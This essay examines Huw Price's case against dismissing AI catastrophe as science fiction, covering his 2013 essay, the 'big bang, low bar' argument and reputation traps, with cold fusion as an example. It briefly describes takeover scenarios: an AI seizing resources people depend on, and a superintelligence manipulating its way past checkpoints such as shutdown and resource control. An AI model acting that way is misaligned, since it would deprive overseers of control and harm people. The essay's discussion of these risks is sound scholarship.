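# Huw Price's arguments against dismissing AI catastrophe as science fiction

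## Who Huw Price is and why he thinks machine intelligence is a real prospect

Huw Price is a philosopher of science who has argued since 2012 that people are too quick to dismiss catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) as science fiction. He does not predict a catastrophe, but he thinks critics dismiss the subject because of its bad reputation and seldom ask how serious the consequences would be if they were wrong. His argument rests on the claim that machines may come to equal or exceed human intelligence, and that nobody has good grounds for assuming humanity would fare well if they did.

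Price spent most of his career on subjects other than AI. The CV on the University of Bonn's *Huw Price* page lists his specialities as the philosophy of time, the foundations of quantum theory, and pragmatism and expressivism, two related approaches that explain a concept by looking at what people do with it. He taught at Sydney from 1989, apart from a spell as professor of logic and metaphysics in Edinburgh, and directed Sydney's Centre for Time from 2002 to 2012. In 2011 he moved to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He was founding academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) from 2012 to 2018, and led the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), also at Cambridge, from its launch in 2016 until October 2021. He retired from his chair in 2020, according to CFI's *Huw Price* page, and has held an emeritus post at Bonn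 since 2022.

### From a taxi in Copenhagen to a research centre

Price's interest in AI risk began by accident. He was on the organising committee for a conference on the nature of time, held in late August 2011 by FQxI, an organisation for research on foundational questions in physics. The conference started aboard a ship from Bergen and finished in Copenhagen. In a talk that had little to do with time, Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype, warned that an AI superior to humans would wipe them out, as the physics blog Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) reported the next day.

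Price and Tallinn happened to share a taxi to the conference dinner. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) tells the story from Price's side. Price asked what Tallinn did these days, and Tallinn answered that he spent much of his time trying to get people to pay more attention to the danger from AI. Tallinn added that in his pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident was at least as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease. Price was familiar with the idea that AI might be dangerous, but he had never met anyone from the software business who took it so seriously.

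Price already knew Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, at Cambridge. Rees had been writing for years about threats to humanity from its own technology. They arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at the university, where the three men met and agreed to set up CSER. The centre's website launched in June 2012. Under Rees's influence, its agenda soon included synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering as well as AI. For some time the centre was mostly a network of people. In the spring of 2015 it still had no physical home and had only just raised the money for three postdoctoral researchers.

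The standard definition of "existential risk", the phrase in the centre's name, comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines it as a risk that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to permanently ruin most of what that life might have become. Price and his co-founders used the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks to the human species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. They left out asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions, which they considered better studied and probably smaller risks. Bostrom agrees that natural risks are smaller, because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years but has no comparable record of surviving the technologies it is now inventing.

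The other idea Price inherited is the "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, put forward in 1965. In the passage, which *Should we be afraid of AI?* reproduces, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, a complaint Price took up in 2012.

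The University of Cambridge announced the planned centre on 25 November 2012. Price told the Associated Press that the worry about AI catastrophe "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern", but that "dismissing the concerns is dangerous" because nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arrive (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*). In the university's own article, he said that if the risks are significant, their reputation as science fiction adds to the danger by keeping them out of serious investigation. He hoped that Cambridge's name would help to change that.

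Press coverage of the launch showed the kind of dismissal Price faced. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator. In *Robot uprising to be studied*, Hill, a columnist for a local newspaper, went through the four dangers on the centre's list. Hill found biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change perfectly reasonable concerns, but called AI "science fiction-y". One column is thin evidence of a general attitude, but it clearly illustrates what Price meant.

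Price had also told the Associated Press that it seemed "a reasonable prediction" that intelligence would escape the constraints of biology in this century or the next. The press reports included almost no reasons for believing this, but he gave his two months later.

### The essay of January 2013

Price sets out his reasons in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (*New York Times*, 2013), where he says he has no great expertise and argues from three propositions.

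1. The level and shape of human intelligence are highly contingent, a product of biological constraints and accidents.
2. Contingent or not, that intelligence makes people what they are and accounts for their success as a species.
3. Technology is likely to provide ways round the biological constraints, either by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

The claim of contingency is based on the limits under which the brain evolved. It had to fit through a mammalian birth canal, survive in a body that moves about in a dangerous world, run on about 1,000 calories a day, and develop from what was there before by mutation and selection over tens of millions of years. An engineer faces none of these limits in the same form. It would be surprising if a solution found under them were also the best one available without them, though Price allows that biology might have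 reached a real maximum.

To explain why this matters, Price compares human intelligence to Mount Fuji. It towers over the surrounding country, and people have lived on it for so many generations that they take its height and shape for granted. Technology might now reshape that mountain or raise others beside it, perhaps higher ones. Life would then no longer be "business as usual", because something that had stayed fixed throughout human history would have begun to change. Price does not claim to know what would follow. Machines might take charge, people might extend their own minds artificially, or there might be successors who think of themselves as descended from humans. He admits that these options are not well formulated, and says it is not even clear who "we" would be in such a world.

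This reasoning does not depend on Good's intelligence explosion. A slow ascent past the human level would also unsettle the landscape, so showing that machines cannot improve themselves at a runaway pace would answer Good but not Price. Price's reasoning does depend on the proposition about technology, which he calls the most contested of the three and spends much of the essay defending.

Some critics object that the claim is too vague to assess because nobody can say what intelligence is. Price answers as a pragmatist, by asking what intelligence does. Roughly, humans differ from other species in being much better at controlling their environment, and one can ask, without using the word "intelligence", whether machines might be better still. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* pointed out that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar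 move. Chalmers's version applies to any self-amplifying capacity that machines could have to a greater degree than people, as long as growth in it goes along with changes in something people care about.

Price gives the same answer to those who see a fundamental difference between minds and computers. He asks why computers could not control the planet more effectively than people do, even if they never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. His example of the danger is an automated furniture factory with one simple goal, which works out that it could raise its output enormously by seizing resources that people depend on.

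He also replies more directly, in two parts, to people who believe in a fundamental difference between biology and machines and to those who point to AI's record of disappointed promises. The first part, which he calls "the blow to the head", is that we can study how the brain works. Most of whatever made humans so intelligent happens in the matter inside the skull, and anyone who understands how that works knows, at least in principle, how to do it artificially. In the second, the "blow from below", he asks sceptics how far AI can get, whether to the level of our fish ancestors or of the early mammals. Wherever they draw the line, they must explain what biology did next that no machine could possibly do. Price says he has no idea what a plausible answer would be.

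Price ends with an analogy he credits to Tallinn. Thinking about AI risk is like wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though accidents are unlikely and belts occasionally make things worse. People still leave them off in taxis, out of optimism or a feeling that caution isn't cool, and Price suspects that worrying about catastrophe has the same image problem. The analogy suits his modest request for a research centre and some attention. It works less well as an account of the evidence, because we know from crash records what seat belts do, while in 2013 there was no record of AI catastrophes and no tested safeguard against them. Price himself had not yet seen "a strong case for being quite as pessimistic as Jaan Tallinn", and he noted that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic either.

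### How far the argument reaches

Price's essay makes a strong case that machine intelligence is possible. The brain is a physical system that produces intelligence, so anyone who thinks no other physical system could do so has to explain why. The essay is less convincing about when such machines might arrive. Price concedes that working out how biology produces intelligence might be beyond us for the foreseeable future, then stops arguing about feasibility and asks whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on that. The question is fair, but it concerns the stakes rather than how likely the machines are.

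Dechter (2013) singled out this passage in *Is AI scary?*, three days after the essay appeared. Eyal Dechter had spent many months trying to build a partly evolutionary AI algorithm. He wrote that he was "not remotely worried" and that he thought his pessimism about the technology was informed. His reply deserves some weight as testimony from someone who knew how hard the problems were. It is weaker as an argument, because he chose not to explain his pessimism, and difficulty with one method in one year is weak evidence about what other methods will do in ten years.

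Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) object in *AI Dangers* that Moore's law describes growth in hardware speed and will run into physical limits, so projecting AI progress from chip progress is a misplaced analogy. This objection counts against a line in the Cambridge announcement, where Price and Tallinn called it irresponsible to assume that the rising curve of computing complexity would not reach the level of the brain. It does not apply to the *New York Times* essay, which contains no such curve.

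The argument from below has its own weakness, because it treats ability as a single scale with fish near the bottom and people at the top. Machines have not gained abilities in that order. As late as 2018, the University of Cambridge was describing work to teach robots "the very difficult things that we find easy", such as picking up groceries. A sceptic can therefore decline to name a point on the scale where machines will stop. But the uneven order of progress doesn't amount to the barrier that Price asked sceptics to identify.

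In April 2016 Price submitted written evidence to a parliamentary committee, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which he described AI as very good at some narrow tasks but lacking the generality of human intelligence. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can, might be only "decades away". By late 2026 the description of AI as narrow is out of date, since single models write software, answer questions across the sciences and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Sceptics can therefore no longer cite AI's poor record as evidence. Engineers got this far mainly by training large neural networks on data, without first working out how the brain does it, so the possibility that the brain's methods are too hard to work out is no longer much reassurance. By Price's own test, control of the environment,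 the matter is less settled, because people still own the machines and decide what to do with them.

None of this progress shows that powerful machines would be dangerous, and the essay offers much less support for that claim. Its three propositions imply that something fundamental will change in ways that are hard to foresee, but they do not mention harm, and such a change could be good. Price writes that he sees "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humanity would survive the transition in reasonable shape, and that without such grounds there is cause for concern.

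Price said in the Cambridge announcement that gorillas are dying out because people control the environment in ways that suit people, not because people are hostile to gorillas. Like the furniture factory, this example shows that a catastrophe would not require malice, but it doesn't show that machines are likely to be indifferent to us. People will design the machines and can try to give them better aims, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans.

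The blogger at Backreaction who had heard Tallinn speak in 2011 went further and expected a truly intelligent species to look after life, because life takes time and resources to create and only the stupid or negligent destroy it. A commenter replied that an AI's values depend on how people build it, and that one whose only goal was to make paperclips would take the Earth apart to make them, however clever it became. Price sides with the commenter in his factory example. But he doesn't argue that something can be intelligent without having decent values, and such an argument would have strengthened his case for danger.

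Bostrom has an example that supports Price in counting a lack of grounds for confidence as a risk. An empty cave is unsafe, in the sense that matters for a decision, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. But Bostrom adds that you should stay out if you reasonably judge that the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit, and judging that requires some idea of how common lions are and how much there is to lose. The essay says very little about how likely a catastrophe is. Price relies mostly on how much there is to lose in his later writing, especially in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), where he holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

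## The argument from the cost of being wrong

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Within a month Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called this "inappropriate and irresponsible" for such an influential journal. Matthew Connelly, a historian, was then CSER's director. That October *Nature* printed their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. Price alone reworked *Nature and the Machines* into *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which *Royal Society Open Science* published in May 2024.

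The title, "Big bang, low bar", is Price's slogan for the rule that bigger disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. He says people in every hazardous trade follow this rule, and his 2013 seat-belt analogy relied on it too. He thinks people overlook it partly because it has no catchy name. He wants the slogan to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", which every science journalist has heard, so that readers can hold journalists to it in the same way.

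### Emergency rooms, courtrooms and O-rings

Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* gives this argument philosophical support. It discusses inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Emergency room doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart attack cases (false positives) to avoid sending home someone who is having one (a false negative). Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Douglas concludes that people, including scientists, should weigh the consequences of their mistakes as well as how often they make them.

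Price also puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss the danger from AI, because dismissing a real danger to everyone alive would be a worse mistake than taking a false one seriously. Courts similarly place the burden mainly on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

Douglas's main example is less one-sided. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Missing tumours makes dioxin look less harmful and encourages weak regulation, while seeing too many encourages unnecessary and burdensome regulation. Douglas says the choice between these errors depends on how much we value health and economic vitality. Price says a great deal about the consequences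 of a false negative on AI, and very little about those of a false positive.

Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours against flying, and Thiokol's managers at first agreed with them. Then NASA officials objected on a conference call. One said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

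Price uses the story to argue that when a danger is too new for anyone to have written a checklist, we should listen to the experts, expect unwelcome news from them, and be wary when people with something at stake attack the experts' motives. He admits that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the system they were worried about, whereas nobody had yet built an AGI. NASA also had people whose job was to assess the warning. No institution had that job for AI in 2023, so Price thinks the responsibility fell on anyone with influence over the discussion, including *Nature*.

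### The charge against *Nature*

*Nature*'s editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with serious discussion of "actual risks". Price calls this kind of dismissiveness "little short of reckless" when the bar for taking a danger seriously is so low. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger, especially with the certainty such stakes require, when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley were warning about it. He says he is not taking a side on whether the danger is real.

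This position is consistent, since you can have no opinion on whether a house will catch fire and still object when someone disconnects the smoke alarm. Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides, but asks readers to be sceptical of the overly dismissive ones, even when they are experts. He says that anyone who finds this unfair has not understood risk management.

The charge fits only part of the editorial. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), the editors complained that doomsday talk encourages nations to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Both claims are about the effects of such talk, and someone could accept Price's rule and still believe them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi,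 2025) reports survey experiments that count against the related worry that such talk distracts people from present harms. Price's charge is stronger against the phrase "actual risks", which presupposes that existential risk isn't one.

The investor Marc Andreessen puts the burden of proof on those who warn of catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning: extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and cannot be tested. But Price's rule is about which risks to ignore, not which claims to believe. For example, a station manager who receives a bomb threat clears the platforms even though he probably doubts that there is a bomb.

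Some philosophers go further than Price. According to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask decision-makers to start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then to work out how humanity might be saved. That may be a good way to list the possibilities, but Price's argument doesn't need the assumption and is better without it. High stakes are a reason to act on a low probability, but they aren't evidence that the probability is higher, so also using them to raise the estimate would count them twice.

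### Checking the numbers

Price writes that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. His source is the physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. But Feynman gives both figures as estimates, so the managers thought they had already achieved 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that, at that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttle programme eventually lost two in 135 flights, about 1 in 68. The correction helps Price's argument, because the mistake he accuses *Nature* of making is more like an overconfident estimate than an ambitious target.

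Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation. At about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year, three serious accidents a year amount to 1 in about 12 million flights, which he rounds to 1 in 10 million. He calls this "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

A rate per flight is hard to apply to something that can happen only once. Airlines know their accident rate because planes take off millions of times a year. Feynman notes that if the shuttle's true risk had been as low as 1 in 100,000, tests would have produced only perfect flights, and nobody could have worked out a precise figure from them. Nobody could establish a risk of 1 in 10 million for AI by trial and error either. It is also unclear what should count as a flight for AI. Humanity runs the risk once if the flight is the whole transition to AGI, but if it is each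 release of a powerful model, 10,000 releases at 1 in 10 million each would add up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

Price also doesn't fully apply his own rule when he uses the aviation figure. Suppose a crash kills 150 people. If the acceptable probability has to fall in proportion to the loss, then for eight billion people it falls from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 500 trillion. Price's figure is an upper bound, so this doesn't contradict him. But nobody could show that any new technology was that safe, so the standard wouldn't help us decide which ones to worry about.

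A reassuring argument would have to prove a lot to meet even the cruder figure. Swoboda and colleagues examine what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which holds that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. People could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid a fully automated economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could manipulate its way past all of these except the first. Even if each checkpoint worked nine times out of ten and they failed independently, all five would fail 1 time in 100,000, which is still a hundred times Price's figure. They probably wouldn't fail independently, since one deception could defeat several at once.

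### What the slogan leaves out

Price gives no expected-value calculation. A simple one helps to show what the height of the bar depends on, though the figures in it are only an illustration. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the loss, *r* the share of the risk that some effort would remove, and *c* the cost of the effort. For someone who simply compares expected benefit with cost, the effort is worthwhile when

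*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*L* × *r*).

Count only the eight billion people now alive, and value each life at $1 million. *L* is then $8,000 trillion.

| Cost of the effort (*c*) | Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Probability above which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 1 in 8 million |
| $10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 800 |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 1.25% (1 in 80) |

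Price's slogan is right that a big bang makes for a low bar, because *L* is so large, but it leaves out how the bar rises with the cost of the precaution. The probability needed to justify spending $1 trillion is 100,000 times higher than the probability needed to justify spending $10 million to the same effect. A probability that easily justifies a research centre may therefore be far too small to justify remaking an industry.

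The slogan also leaves out *r*, the share of the risk that the spending removes. Even if a danger is enormous and fairly likely, spending money on it is wasteful if nothing we do can reduce it. Removing 1% of the risk for $10 million is an optimistic assumption, since at that rate $1 billion would remove all of it. One part in a million may be too pessimistic. Price's argument does not establish where *r* falls between these two values, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the spending is 10,000 times higher at the lower value than at the higher one.

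The same gap appears in a recent argument close to Price's. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, holds that high-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research. A critic in the comments quotes him as saying it is enough if there is a 1% chance that, within a decade, we develop technology we can't be confident humanity would survive. The chance of catastrophe could be lower. If the technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, *p* would be 1 in 1,000, which would justify the $10 million programme that removes 1% of the risk but not the trillion-dollar one.

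The critic's main objection was about *r*. He argued that nobody can study a superintelligence that doesn't exist, or regulate it without knowing what kind of technology it will be. He assumed that current language models are not on the way to AGI, but progress during 2026 has weakened that assumption considerably. If today's systems are early versions of the dangerous ones, researchers can learn something useful from them now.

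Swoboda and colleagues discuss another reason to think that special effort would achieve little. According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only when people are careless, malicious or badly regulated. We already have reasons to deal with those failings, so we needn't devote much effort to scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues answer that we may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most. That seems right, though it is a better reason for research than for any expensive remedy.

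### Tiny chances of vast harm

If a large enough disaster justifies attention at any probability, anyone can demand attention by inventing a larger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a version Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if Pascal multiplies the prize by even a tiny chance that it is real, he should hand over the wallet.

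Price accepts that this point is reasonable. He replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are in any case "very far from tiny". His evidence for the second claim is a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, whose respondents worked on long-term AI risk and so did not represent the field as a whole. If the probability really is several per cent, though, ordinary prudence is enough and we don't need a special rule about unlikely disasters. Price's rule matters most when the probability is small, which is also when the mugging objection is strongest.

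Price could have given a better answer to Pascal's mugging, since he mostly counts people who are already alive. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes writers who assign "nontrivial" probabilities to enormous future benefits without offering much new evidence. One of them gives a 0.01% chance to a future containing 10^52 happy people, and concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by 1 part in 10^20 would create 10^28 extra lives. Price's argument doesn't depend on such large numbers. If the loss is fixed at $8,000 trillion, a 1 in 10^20 chance of preventing it is worth less than a hundredth of a cent, which is too little to justify paying the mugger. This answer is weaker if Price also counts "the future of the biosphere", which he mentions in passing and never tries to value.

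Every general rule about tiny probabilities has problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas define "recklessness" as the view that any good outcome, however good, is worth giving up for a minute chance of some sufficiently enormous one. That sounds absurd, but rejecting it is awkward too. Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering similar exchanges, each for a vastly longer life at a very slightly lower probability. Each exchange looks good, but after 10,000 of them your chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 20,000. To avoid that result, you must either refuse an exchange that looks good or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

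It would be unfair to blame Price for having no complete theory. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* suggests a more practical test. Before trusting a product of probability and impact, we should be confident of a lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the impact, and have looked for other hypotheses whose product is at least as large. Price's figure of eight billion lives caps the immediate loss of life, but a lower limit for the probability is much harder to find.

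### When nobody knows the probability

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that there is no standard method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that each published figure reflects one person's judgement of factors such as timelines and the difficulty of making AI safe. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers must often work with rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. He is right about the need to choose, but he overstates the similarity between the two cases. Feynman describes seals that had come back eroded from earlier flights and 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket launches, whereas there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

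Many philosophers think we shouldn't ask for a single probability when evidence is this thin. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* describes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, some philosophers would give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

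Sometimes a range of probabilities is enough to make a decision. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 20%. If the $10 million research programme removes 1% of the risk, it is worthwhile anywhere in that range, because its threshold is only 1 in 8 million. The trillion-dollar programme has a threshold of 1.25%, which falls inside the range, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the true probability. Price's reply to the objection therefore works well for research and much less well for expensive action.

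A critic who wanted to extend the range much lower, perhaps below 1 in 8 million, would find that difficult to justify. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains that when an argument yields a very small probability, the chance that the argument itself is wrong can matter more than the result. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at 1 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were, the overall risk is at least 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the sceptic's figure. This supports Price's demand that dismissive experts allow for their own mistakes. But the calculation still needs an estimate of how large the risk would be if the sceptic were wrong, which is a matter of judgement.

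### The cost of waiting

Caution can also kill people. If AI would have produced a cure, delaying AI because of a danger that turns out not to exist means patients die because of a false positive. Bostrom has become more interested in this kind of harm. AI Directory's *Nick Bostrom advanced AI risks may be worth it* contrasts the worst cases in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with his more recent argument that the benefits of advanced AI may justify some risk.

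Suppose that delaying AI by a year held back treatments that would have saved 1% of the roughly 60 million people who die each year. About 600,000 more people would die. Suppose the delay also removed 1% of the risk of human extinction. Counting only people now alive, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if the risk without the delay was above 0.75%. Many people who worry about AI think the risk is higher than that, but a critic who puts it at 0.1% could accept all of Price's reasoning and still oppose the delay.

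Price can reply that *Big Bang, Low Bar* calls for attention to the risk and for a research community that deals with short-term and long-term dangers together, not for a delay, and that neither of these need hold up any medicine. But he also asks whether AGI is "clear for launch" and suggests an acceptable risk of at most 1 in 10 million. Enforcing that standard would stop AGI altogether. Some defenders of caution would add that a delay, unlike extinction, is reversible. That is true for humanity as a whole, but the delay would be irreversible for patients who died before a treatment arrived.

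### Whether to trust the people giving the warning

*Nature*'s editors suggested that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on motives unless they affect the credibility of the advice. Sometimes they do, as when a commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* argued that AI companies will always say AGI is close, because some of them could go bankrupt if investors stopped believing it.

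This is a good reason to discount what a company says about its own progress, but a weaker reason to discount warnings of catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, and that academics and others without AI executives' potential self-interest also signed the 2023 public statement on extinction risk from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the paper's arguments without trusting him.

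The experts may also be mistaken. Boisjoly knew his seals, but an expert on neural networks has no comparable experience of how a society would respond to machines cleverer than people. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, assess the risk so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. They take this as a reason to consider more drastic steps. The disagreement is certainly a reason not to dismiss the risk, but it can't show that *p* is above 1.25%. A drastic step costing a trillion dollars would be worth taking only if *p* were that high, even if the step removed 1% of the danger.

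## The argument from scientific reputation and the cold fusion case

A low threshold for taking a danger seriously does not help if nobody is willing to check whether the danger meets it. Price thinks this can happen when a subject has such a bad reputation that researchers damage their own by investigating it. He calls this a reputation trap. His fullest account of one, *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022), is about cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature, rather than AI.

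The trap reinforces itself. Scientists reject a claim, perhaps for good reasons, and the subject gets a bad reputation. Most people then avoid it, because anyone who examines it with an open mind risks sharing that reputation. Journals and reporters avoid it too, and any new evidence goes unread. Outsiders notice that no respectable scientist takes the subject seriously and conclude, without weighing the new evidence, that the original verdict was right.

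Price accepts that reputation is usually useful in science, because researchers can't keep reopening every question. It sometimes leads them to dismiss correct ideas, as when doctors ridiculed the idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. That idea was eventually accepted, and its proponents won a Nobel Prize for the discovery, but Price worries that a warning about a catastrophe might not be taken seriously in time.

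### CSER as a counterweight

Price later told the press that in the spring of 2012 he had said to Martin Rees that some of the topics they wanted to study had a poor reputation. Rees agreed, and said that was why the project was important. They decided that CSER should be a "reputational counterweight". It would use the good name of Cambridge and CSER's supporters to make neglected risks respectable enough to study, and so help establish which ones mattered.

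CSER later won a grant for work on extreme technological risks, and part of that work dealt with the culture of science. In April 2017 it held a workshop on the subject at Trinity College, Cambridge. The speakers included Heather Douglas and several researchers whom the organisers called their "mavericks" because the researchers felt they had run into reputational trouble in their work. Their fields included AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion.

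This plan is somewhat awkward, since it relies on people listening because of who is speaking, the same habit that creates reputation traps. Cambridge's name could get a bad idea heard as easily as a good one. That does little harm if people then examine the idea properly, as the founders intended.

### Cold fusion and Price's bets

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, and reported more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could explain. Many laboratories tried to replicate the result, and most failed. By 1 May, when two Caltech scientists attacked the claim at a physics meeting in Baltimore, many physicists considered the matter closed. A US Department of Energy panel reported in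 November that it had seen no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. It opposed a special research programme but favoured modest support for careful experiments.

Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, quote the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who in 1994 called cold fusion a pariah field. Goodstein noticed that the researchers who carried on felt under siege and rarely criticised one another, for fear of giving outsiders more ammunition, and that "crackpots flourish" in such conditions. A reputation trap can therefore lower the quality of work in a field, making its bad reputation more deserved than it was at the start.

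Price took up the subject in 2011, when the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi claimed to have a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. In a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Price argued that it was irrational to ignore such claims, because investigating them would cost little and wrongly dismissing them might waste a generation of progress towards clean energy. He suggested a prize for the first reliable replication. Over the next few months, he was struck that journalists wrote almost nothing about Rossi, even as a possible fraud. He put this down to the trap, because a reporter would have had to mention that Rossi's investors held the "taboo" view that cold fusion might be real science.

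In a second essay, in March 2019, Price proposed that cold fusion would deserve serious attention if it had even a 5% chance of being real. That threshold seems reasonable for a modest research grant, though he doesn't derive it from costs and benefits. His later argument that cold fusion meets the threshold is weaker. He points out that one of the 18 reviewers the Department of Energy consulted in 2004, or more than 5%, found the evidence completely convincing, but the share of reviewers who believe something is not the probability that it is true.

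Several critics had meanwhile bet against Price at long odds. He would win if, within three years, either Rossi or Robert Godes, an inventor in Berkeley, produced evidence that made it more than 50% likely that his device gave out substantial excess heat. By March 2019 Price had conceded that Rossi wouldn't win it for him, and that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with a backer. He still thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Godes had succeeded. Three physicists settled the bets in mid-2019, deciding that neither man's evidence met the 50% threshold. They were more open than some of Price's opponents to the idea that the field cleared the lower bar.

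Losing these bets counts against Price's reading of the evidence, since he had expected to win, but it doesn't refute his view that cold fusion deserved a look. In his 2022 paper he gave at least 80% credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that, according to a press report he quotes, planned to have a boiler on the market in 2023. Four years after that paper, Messinger and colleagues were still waiting for someone to release a working prototype. Price's example suggests that people who worry about reputation traps can overcorrect for them.

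Google had also paid about 30 researchers to look at cold fusion again. They reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no sign of it, though they had struggled to create the conditions that its supporters think it needs. Price was pleased that they had thought it worth investigating. Google's name encouraged others to study it too. The European Union gave nearly €10 million to two projects, an agency of the US Department of Energy gave about $10 million to eight, and the chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said the Google paper had given his group its impetus. This later work is the best evidence in the story for CSER's idea of a counterweight, because Google's reputation made the subject safer to study even though its own study had found nothing.

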